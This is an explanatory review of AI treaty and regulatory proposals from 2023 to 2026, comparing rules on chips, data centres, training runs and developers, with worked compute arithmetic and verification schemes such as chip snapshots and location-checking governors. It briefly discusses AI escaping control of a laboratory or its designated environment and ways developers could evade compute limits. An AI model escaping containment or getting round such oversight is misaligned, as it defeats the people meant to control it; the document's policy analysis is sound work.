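# How published AI treaty proposals combine rules on chips, facilities, training runs and developers, 2023 to 2026

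## The four things the proposals regulate, and why they regulate more than one

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and lawyers have published draft treaties and plans that would limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most are meant to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The proposals regulate up to four things: the specialised chips that AI runs on, the facilities that house the chips, the training runs that produce new models, and the developers, the organisations that carry out those runs. A few also regulate something else, such as research into better training methods.

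Some proposals are draft treaties, with articles that a state could in principle sign. The main provision of Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a long annotated draft. Other proposals are plans that nobody has put into legal language, but they specify limits and duties in enough detail to compare with a treaty. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan of this kind for delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). None of these proposals is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for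 theirs does not yet exist.

### From the chip factory to the company

A developer might train a large language model with 10^26 arithmetic operations, using 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about four months. A regulator could intervene at several points in this process.

The first thing the proposals regulate is AI chips, such as the H100, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. A rule could cover the machines, the factory's output, or the sale, export or possession of chips. Depending on which it covers, the duty would fall on the manufacturer, the exporter or the owner. A chip registry, which records which AI chips exist,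 where they are and who holds them, usually needs information from all three.

Next, the 10,000 chips go into a data centre drawing roughly 10 megawatts. The company that runs the data centre may have no part in designing the model, since cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour. Rules on the facility therefore bind its operator or the state where it stands. The operator may have to make a facility declaration, which tells an authority that the site holds AI chips and usually opens the site to inspection. It may also have to check who its customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrowed the idea of customer checks from banking, where firms must establish who their clients are.

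The proposals also regulate the training run, an automated process that adjusts the billions of numbers ("weights") inside the model until it performs well. These rules depend on the size of the computation. The developer might need a training licence before starting, or the run might exceed a run limit, the total above which training is prohibited. Drafters are interested in this stage largely because, once the weights exist, anyone who obtains the file can copy it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) contrasts hardware with software, which costs almost nothing to reproduce and easily crosses borders.

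The fourth thing the proposals regulate is the company. Developer obligations apply to the organisation from one model to the next. They can cover much that a count of computing operations doesn't measure, such as how the company assesses risk, whether outsiders test its systems, what it reports and what it pays if something goes wrong. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that frontier AI law should mainly, though not only, regulate companies. It argues that American law already regulates banks and insurers as entities because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

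A treaty places all of these duties on states first. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each party promises not to conduct oversized training runs or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. National law must then impose the duty on companies. Plans for a domestic regulator impose duties on companies directly.

Some rules also belong to more than one layer. Aguirre describes chips that stop after a licensed amount of training until someone renews the permission. These chips would enforce a rule about training runs, but the manufacturer would be the one required to build them that way.

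### Register, declare, report, license, prohibit, hold liable

Knowing which layer a proposal covers says little about how strict it is. That depends on the verb.

Rules on registering, declaring and reporting leave the activity lawful but penalise the failure to disclose it. An owner registers chips, an operator or a state declares a site, and a developer reports an event such as a training run. Licensing makes the activity unlawful until an authority approves it, and the authority can refuse or attach conditions. Under a prohibition, no one can apply for permission, although drafters often keep an exception. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let their technical body authorise larger training runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

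Liability applies after harm has occurred, so developers don't need permission beforehand. Aguirre would make developers of AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous strictly liable, meaning victims need not prove fault, and jointly liable with everyone else responsible for the product. A developer could face ordinary fault-based liability instead by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or adequately controlled. Aguirre hopes the legal risk will scare companies into holding back, but also wants licences, arguing that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public.

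A proposal can describe a licensing rule as a reporting rule. Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft states that parties shall "report" training runs of more than 10^22 operations before they begin. A few lines later, it in effect creates a demanding licence by requiring written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom may withhold it.

For the same reason, two texts can both cover chips and have little in common. Scher and colleagues would have each state submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days, giving location, type, quantity and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would take 14 days' notice and prior approval. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could not import advanced chips unless an international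 agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. The test there is the quality of the importing country's law. Under the register, the question is where a particular chip is this week. (Scher and colleagues also want an export barrier, with a presumption against sales to non-parties, the states that have not joined.)

A third version puts the chip rule inside a facility rule. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would license cloud providers and data centres above a certain computing speed, and would require them to track their hardware and check their customers as conditions of the licence. Developers would need a separate licence to train large models, and those who build applications on a licensed model would need a third.

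### FLOP and FLOP/s

Nearly every number in these proposals is in FLOP or FLOP/s, which are easy to confuse. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of connected chips can compute. The proposals therefore set limits on training runs in FLOP and limits on clusters in FLOP/s. A cluster limit is the computing speed above which a group of connected chips must be declared or licensed, or is prohibited.

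Chips differ in speed, so drafters often express speed in H100-equivalents, after a familiar chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s (about 10^15) for 16-bit numbers. The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

A worked example connects the units. Take 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, and let them train a model in 8-bit precision. Real training keeps chips busy only part of the time, so assume 50 percent utilisation, which is realistic but on the optimistic side. The doubling from 8-bit precision and the halving from utilisation cancel out:

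16 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years.

Those two totals are the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires approval for runs above 10^22 and bans runs above 10^24. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the lower threshold in a week, which the drafters accept, but would need two years of uninterrupted computing to reach the upper one. With 160 undeclared chips, reaching the upper threshold would take about ten weeks. The run limits are therefore effective only if the cluster limit keeps undeclared clusters small, and anyone who changes one limit has to reconsider the other.

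A figure in FLOP/s can describe either a data centre's capacity or the speed of a running AI system. ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100 H100s, applies to the computing capacity of a data centre. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a finished AI system may compute its outputs.

### Why drafters combine the layers

The drafters fear models with dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to regulate those abilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Even after training, many properties of frontier models are hard for their own developers to verify directly, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. So drafters regulate the amount of computation instead, which Aguirre concedes is a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk.

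Even this proxy, the total FLOP of a training run, is hard for outsiders to see, because the figure is in a company's logs and a rival government has no reason to trust it. Hardware is easier to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists five reasons for building verification on computing power: frontier AI needs it, large amounts of it are detectable, owners can deny others access to it, it comes in measurable quantities, and few companies make or hold it. A limit on training runs therefore depends on rules about chips and buildings. If inspectors know where the large clusters are and can watch how they are used, a developer has few places to carry out a prohibited run.

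Hardware rules also depend on rules about how chips are used. The same H100s can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, so even a perfect registry would allow the largest training run in history if it used registered chips. Hardware rules could prevent such a run on their own only by removing the hardware, so a proposal that lets the chips stay also needs a rule about what people may do with them. Scher and colleagues consider destroying AI chips and halting their production. This would lengthen the time a country needs for breakout, which means leaving or openly violating the agreement and racing to a dangerous system before others can stop it. They decide against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring the chips' use is feasible.

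The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to combine rules on developers and facilities. The developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company that owns the computers checks the notice before granting access. Each party holds information that the other could otherwise misstate, so the facility's duty makes the developer's duty harder to evade. The Board acknowledges that a developer can still rent computers in a country that doesn't require these checks, which is one reason for wanting a treaty.

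Developer obligations and research rules address a different weakness, which is that limits on training runs become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the run limit would then permit models it was meant to block. An authority can lower the limit, but each cut brings in smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research that would speed up the decline in required computation. A duty to assess and test models is less sensitive to the trend, since it concerns what a system can do, however little computation its training took. But it binds only organisations that the authorities know about, so it would miss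 a secret project.

It is harder to say how many drafters accept the full argument. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals policy by policy. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four require an authority's approval before training, and two license developers or users. Half of the eight are studies of how to verify an agreement, so the count leans towards hardware. Still, one would expect this order of frequency if drafters start from what inspectors can count.

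### Layers of regulation and layers of verification

Some of the same literature uses "layers" in another sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "six layers of verification", which are largely independent ways of checking whether a state is following the rules: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All six could be used to check compliance with a single rule, such as a limit on training runs.

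Baker and colleagues intend each verification check, fully implemented, to be able to establish compliance by itself, so that if one fails, the others still work. Layers of regulation mostly lack that redundancy. Without facility declarations, a limit on training runs may still exist, but no one can tell whether a large cluster is exceeding it.

Verification in Baker and colleagues' scheme also has two parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was used as its owners claim, and that there is no large-scale undeclared computing, either as unexplained activity in a known data centre or in an unreported one.

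## 2023: the first designs, from chip monitoring to a global limit on training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) set out a detailed scheme for both of these checks. It describes how a government could discover whether anyone had used a large stock of AI chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme leaves the choice of rule to governments, which could use it to enforce a cap on total FLOP, a restriction on what the training data may contain, or a duty to get approval before a run.

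Shavit starts from the problem that training a model for medical research and training one for cybercrime take the same chips in the same buildings, and only the code and data differ. A government that can't tell the two apart may block both. Shavit saw this already happening in October 2022, when the United States stopped sales of high-performance chips to China, partly because it feared what Chinese users might do with them.

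### Snapshots, transcripts and a chip directory

The scheme begins on the chip. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, and the weights on each chip change with every step of training. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. After each copy, the firmware computes a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The owner stores the copy, while the hash stays in protected memory on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.

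A snapshot alone is a list of numbers that could have come from any model. The developer would therefore also keep a transcript of each training run: the data in order of use, the settings, and copies of the full weights at intervals. When inspectors found a hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would pick a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeat only the training between them, and check whether the result is close to the recorded one. Because transcripts contain trade secrets, the developer would at first hand over only their hashes, and the two sides would do the comparison on a small cluster that both trust, with no outside connection.

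Inspectors also need to know whose chips to examine. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international consortium would count the chips these plants made and track them through cutting and packaging to the final buyer. A directory would list each chip's serial number and its buyer. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them. Inspectors would then pick chips from the directory at random and visit them, or have them sent to a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

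The scheme fails if any of these parts is missing. Without the directory, a developer could train a forbidden model on a few thousand secretly bought chips and show inspectors only its declared chips, whose logs would be clean. Without the snapshots, inspectors could find every chip but would have to trust the developer's account of what it had computed, and the developer could hand over transcripts of only the lawful runs. Without the transcripts, inspectors couldn't tell whether a snapshot held part of an enormous model or part of a student project. And if nobody examined the chips in person, a skilled owner could forge the logs, since security specialists generally assume that unlimited physical access defeats a chip's protections.

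Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, only enough to hit one that took part. Shavit gives an example with ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP that takes 30 days. Such a run needs about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800. A few of those will happen not to have taken a snapshot, so the probability q that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is about 0.00012. If inspectors check s chips, the probability p of catching the run is

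p = 1 − (1 − q)^s

To have a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat, inspectors must check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. A cheat gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling.

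The inspection workload grows as the run gets smaller. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from the lawful part of a run is not evidence of a violation.

The weakest part of the design was the transcript check. It adapts a method for proving who trained a model, and researchers had already found ways to fool that method with fake records. Shavit needed a check that was harder to fool, because a government might be willing to use more computing to forge a record than it had used for the training run, but he left this as an open problem. He also had no reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips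 already sold might lack the necessary security features. The scheme also could not control copies of a model once its weights existed.

Shavit's proposal covers chips and data centres thoroughly and makes training runs visible, but it requires little of developers beyond keeping records and submitting to checks. The dangers he describes in his introduction are also less severe than those in later treaty proposals. He mentions criminals using code-writing models for ransomware, and companies or countries skimping on testing because they can't verify that their rivals are being careful.

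### The compute cap treaty

Shavit did not specify a rule, but Miotti and Wasil proposed one in November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has fourteen articles and would require states to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits, risk assessments and protection against theft. The preamble describes the risks from AI as at least as severe as those from nuclear war. It lists both uncontrolled systems and human misuse as dangers, and states that races between countries and companies make a catastrophe more likely.

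Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, described 10^24 as around the size of ChatGPT. Based on Shavit's figures for earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23, would fall in the regulated band, and Google's PaLM, at 2.56 × 10^24, would be over the limit. The treaty prohibits possession and use as well as development, by armies as well as companies, and has no exception for models that already exist, so Google would have had to switch PaLM off.

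A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they take. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains", and human-level AI as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks and isn't confined to one field. Miotti points out that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, so a prosecutor could have argued that it met the definition of human-level AI. The FLOP limits are easier to apply, but the treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, and developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A literal reading would therefore exclude most of the computation in a modern training run.

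A single article covers both chips and facilities. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities, in a way that lets others verify declared sites and detect secret ones. The treaty doesn't specify how they would do this or define "large". It also has no registry of individual chips and no controls on making or selling them. Its definition of advanced hardware includes any chip that could build a system above 10^21 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 16-chip cluster, one H100 would reach this lower threshold in about twelve days, so regulators could hardly police it through declarations of large sites and would depend on small developers coming forward.

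Each state would enforce the treaty within its own borders. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto action. States would also have to build and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from users. Developers would have to report evidence of danger, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The parties promise only to negotiate an international agency to verify compliance and a protocol for independent investigators. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries had ratified it. A party could leave with six months' notice, and the articles contain no penalties for states that stay out.

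So the treaty is strong on training runs but much weaker on the hardware rules needed to check compliance with its limit. Two years later, Scher and colleagues also set their ban at 10^24 FLOP, and added the missing chip and inspection rules. By then the same threshold was a looser limit, because training methods had improved. At the threefold yearly gain they cite, a 10^24 FLOP training run in 2025 could achieve what would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* allows for such changes through a yearly conference in Geneva to review the threshold. The draft was still in circulation in July 2026, when *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cited it.

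Miotti and Wasil took some of their principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and others from a 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Miotti refers to as a related proposal. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposed much the same combination of limits on training that fall as algorithms improve, a commission to monitor compliance, and a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. It also proposed giving states access to safe models so that they would have less reason to race to build their own.

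### One laboratory above the limit

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a shared laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. MAGIC would work in a facility cut off from the internet, under military-style secrecy, and share the benefits among member states. No one else could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.

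Members would enforce the limit by requiring cloud companies to refuse any training run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. It would not cover a developer with its own data centre. For the longer term, the plan adds hardware rules, under which members would build the chip directory Shavit proposed and deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. MAGIC therefore covers chips, cloud facilities and training runs. The paper also suggests a lower threshold above which developers would face audits and reporting requirements. It addresses the risk of losing control over a general-purpose system and largely leaves aside the misuse of smaller models.

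The compute cap treaty's agency would study very powerful systems, and could lift the moratorium for everybody if there were compelling evidence that people can build superintelligence safely. But no article permits the agency to exceed the limit to collect that evidence. Miotti's proposal, by contrast, would make development above the threshold illegal "except within MAGIC".

One early critic argued that the exemption undermines the reason for having a cap, which is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. An AI that escapes control is just as dangerous if it escapes from an international laboratory. If the limit is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it too, for projects they consider vital. If it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the consortium shouldn't cross it either. The critic also thought the exemption would be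 hard to defend in public, because people may accept that everyone must stop at a certain point but are less likely to accept that a more responsible group will go on without them.

Hausenloy and colleagues justify the exemption by arguing that much of the danger comes from competition. A company that pauses to investigate a worrying result loses ground to its rivals, whereas a monopoly can take its time. MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to rebuild their abilities in a form that researchers can understand and constrain. It would move on slowly to more capable models only if that succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. They also argue that testing a finished model is too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. A single facility would let overseers watch throughout and abort the run.

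This answers the critic for the early work, which would repeat what companies had already done. It is less convincing for the later work, which could begin only after proof of safety that, Miotti concedes, AI experts do not know how to provide. Until they do, the exemption should permit very little, and keeping to that limit would depend largely on whether the consortium's members held back once they owned the only laboratory able to continue. People who think these systems are dangerous mainly because companies rush will see the monopoly as a large gain, but those who think the control problem is unsolved at any speed will see the consortium as another developer of dangerous systems.

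Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single secretive institution might do safety research more slowly than many independent groups, and they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. The institution's discoveries could also be hazardous. If a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it would make the largest models more powerful. They leave political feasibility aside. Miotti went on to co-write *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan based on licences. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal posted on an online forum, builds directly on MAGIC but would put most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities.

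### Certifying governments instead of companies

MAGIC and the compute cap treaty both require states to accept a prohibition first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed a less demanding plan. It would create an International AI Organization to certify that a country's regulation of AI meets minimum international standards, and would leave the regulation of companies to governments.

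Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. National regulators apply the pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. Trager and colleagues found similar arrangements in shipping, where ports can detain vessels from states that neglect the rules, and in the international campaign against money laundering.

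Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trade bans usually suffer from free riding, since each state would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement itself a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own access to the market, and states would have to coordinate to stop enforcing the rules. The paper cites research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

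Leaving companies to national regulators may also appeal to countries that fear foreign inspectors will steal secrets from their leading AI laboratories, because no foreign inspector has to enter unless the country asks for help. The drawback is that everyone must trust the national regulator. The money-laundering body deals with this by evaluating whether authorities enforce their rules in practice, and an AI organisation would need to do the same. Tracing imports could be harder than tracing aircraft, because a finished product doesn't show which model helped to design it.

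Trager and colleagues list the widest range of risks of the four designs, from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety and possible catastrophe. Their design relies mainly on obligations for developers, imposed through national law. Export controls cover chips, and the paper recommends exploring a registry of chip owners. It has no facility declarations as such, and no limit on training runs, because the standards would be set later, as states agreed on them. It also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues reason that serious risks will probably arise first in private companies, and that arms control would take longer. A government could therefore avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry, which the compute cap treaty would not allow.

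*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that also recommends its own treaty, cites the certification plan. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, also from 2025, uses the same mechanism, with access to advanced chips as the incentive.

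## 2024 and early 2025: two plans built on licences

The compute cap treaty of 2023 would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP but gave inspectors few ways to find a violation. In October 2024, Miotti and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, which raises the ceiling a thousandfold and adds a licensing system below it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in February 2025, sets the same ceiling on training and also calls for licences, but it relies more on chips that enforce limits themselves and on the threat of ruinous lawsuits.

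Miotti and co-authors sought a response to the risk of human extinction that would hold for at least 20 years. In the first phase, "Safety", countries would pass laws strict enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for two decades. In the second, "Stability", international institutions would keep rogue projects or rivalry between states from causing those laws to collapse. In the last, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that people can control. The licences belong to the first phase, so a country could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

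### Three licences

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded and runs, presents *A Narrow Path* as its comprehensive policy proposal in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). In its brief on a new AI regulator, ControlAI explains who would need which licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The application would have to include a detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. ControlAI takes the standard for these plans from the voluntary commitments that leading companies made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so the licence would largely turn existing promises into legal conditions.

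Cloud providers and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of computing capacity need the compute licence, which requires them to track hardware and check customers. Under the full plan, cloud providers should also be able to shut down a customer's computation. The training licence depends heavily on the customer checks, because a developer that rents its computers can't start a large run until a licensed provider has identified it.

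The application licence has no counterpart in the 2023 designs. A model can become more dangerous after the regulator has licensed it, for instance when another company trains it further. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would therefore need a licence, which would be approved automatically if the application adds no significant capability. A firm that used the model to summarise medical notes would presumably get automatic approval, while one that retrained it to run laboratory experiments unsupervised would face a review. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the gain in capability triggers the review, rather than a fixed amount of post-training.

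In the American version of its brief, ControlAI adds a reason for this licence: under the sector-by-sector regulation that some members of Congress prefer, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. Under the brief, an automatically approved application would still need any permission its own sector requires.

The word "significant" is the weak point, because somebody has to decide whether an upgrade is significant before anyone has reviewed it, and the applicant knows the most about the product. A regulator could also use fewer licences. Lawfare describes a system with a single licence, granted before development begins, whose conditions continue through training and deployment.

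### How the thresholds fit together

ControlAI's brief gives only the levels at which licensing starts. Koopmanschap and Barten, who worked from the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, also list the levels at which the plan imposes a ban: 10^27 FLOP of training and a computing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. Each is a hundred times the corresponding licensing level.

The limits on training and on speed also match each other. Assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, as in the earlier 16-chip example. A data centre just under the licensing level has about 100 H100s, and to reach the size of run that needs a training licence it would take

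10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, just under the upper limit on speed, would also need about three years to reach the prohibited total, because dividing 10^27 by 10^19 gives the same answer. Few developers would wait that long, but one that managed to link ten of the small sites could finish the 10^25 run in under four months, and none of them would be large enough to need a compute licence.

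### Prohibitions that apply at any size

Because the licences cover only large models, the plan also bans four things regardless of how much computation they use. One ban is on building superintelligence, which the brief defines only as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks". Another is on developing or deploying AI without a safety case, a robust argument for why the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. A third is on AI that can escape the environment its developer has designated for it. The developer's own authorisation would be no defence if the regulator thought the system had unsafe access to outside networks.

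The last ban is on AI that improves or develops other AI, "particularly those not directly written by humans". That phrase describes every neural network, since the weights come from training rather than from a programmer. This may be the most restrictive rule in the plan because, taken literally, it would prohibit the common practice of training one model on another's output, even far below 10^25 FLOP.

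Developers who broke these bans could lose their licences and be prosecuted, and the regulator could delete their systems. The full plan would even allow a company to be dissolved and its assets auctioned. An AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order that a model or application be shut down.

According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through one international entity overseen by strong institutions. The plan's joint research project is called GUARD. The arrangement resembles MAGIC, the shared laboratory proposed in 2023, and is open to the same objection.

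A critic who tested *A Narrow Path* against Chinese politics objected that it requires national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which China's political system doesn't readily provide. Local officials might also protect a laboratory that brings their region growth and prestige. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors to shield local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic would accept a regulator that isn't independent if it is competent and open to outside checks. China's nuclear regulators already work this way, inside Party-led ministries but alongside IAEA inspectors.

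This seems a reasonable repair, and it makes the plan rely more on inspection and less on the licence. A foreign government has little reason to trust a licence from a regulator that answers to the same leaders as the laboratory. The critic's other complaint is harder to answer. The plan doesn't address the danger of a state defecting until the second phase, after countries have already given something up, and China's reasons to comply will weaken as it learns to make its own advanced chips.

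### Aguirre's way of counting

In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that governments must prevent superintelligence and manage the powerful general-purpose systems that companies already sell. He wants the limits against superintelligence to be as crisp as possible, but expects many grey areas in managing the systems already on sale.

A precise limit on computation needs a standard method of counting it. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as NIST in the United States, to define that method. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* propose counting a computation if a different result from it could have changed the model's output. The count includes training, fine-tuning and preparing data. If another model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change.

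Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the company reported only the small model's training run, that model would stay below every threshold in either plan. Aguirre's rule adds the large model's compute, so the small model's total is at least 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the permitted maximum. The rule also covers a trick that the critic of *A Narrow Path* described, in which a laboratory trains several models below the licensing level and merges them. The merged model's total would include the compute used to train each of them.

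As an exception, if people look at a number of trial models and discard most of them, the compute used to train the discarded ones doesn't count toward the limit. A company could therefore use far more than 10^27 FLOP to find out what works and then train a final model under the limit.

Developers would report the total computation for any model above 10^25 FLOP, or for any model running faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s. Quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but eventually every output would come with cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. The hard caps are 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s while running. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the lower pair as licensing thresholds, but in Aguirre's text they trigger reporting, and whether a developer needs approval depends mostly on what the system can do.

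Much of the enforcement would happen on the chips themselves. Each AI chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use these messages to locate it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station that sent the query. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other, or permit a fixed amount of computation at a time. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep running. Aguirre suggests that a chip could need approval from several governors before it runs, which would let rival states share control. He thinks existing chips could support a first version, but lasting security would require new designs.

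In the appendixes' worked example, the United States begins alone by asking companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It may lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow. Within about a year, developers register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chipmakers build in the controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA. Chips report their use directly to the agency, which can lower the caps as methods improve or raise them given something close to a proof of safety. Members restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay out.

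### Tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes regulating systems below the caps by capability. He uses AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he considers that combination the most acute danger. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long, consequential tasks without much supervision. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was never trained for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A system's tier depends on how many of these three properties it has.

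| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus set features such as a permanent off-switch |
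| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that is general but neither autonomous nor expert, which puts it in RT-1. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also in RT-1 because it performs at expert level in one narrow field. MuZero, a program that learned several games on its own, counts as both general and expert, so it would fall in RT-2.

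The guarantees in RT-3 are meant to resemble those in other safety-critical industries. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of an event, together with a reason to believe the number. Nobody can yet supply such a guarantee for a highly capable neural network, so for now RT-3 would work much like a ban.

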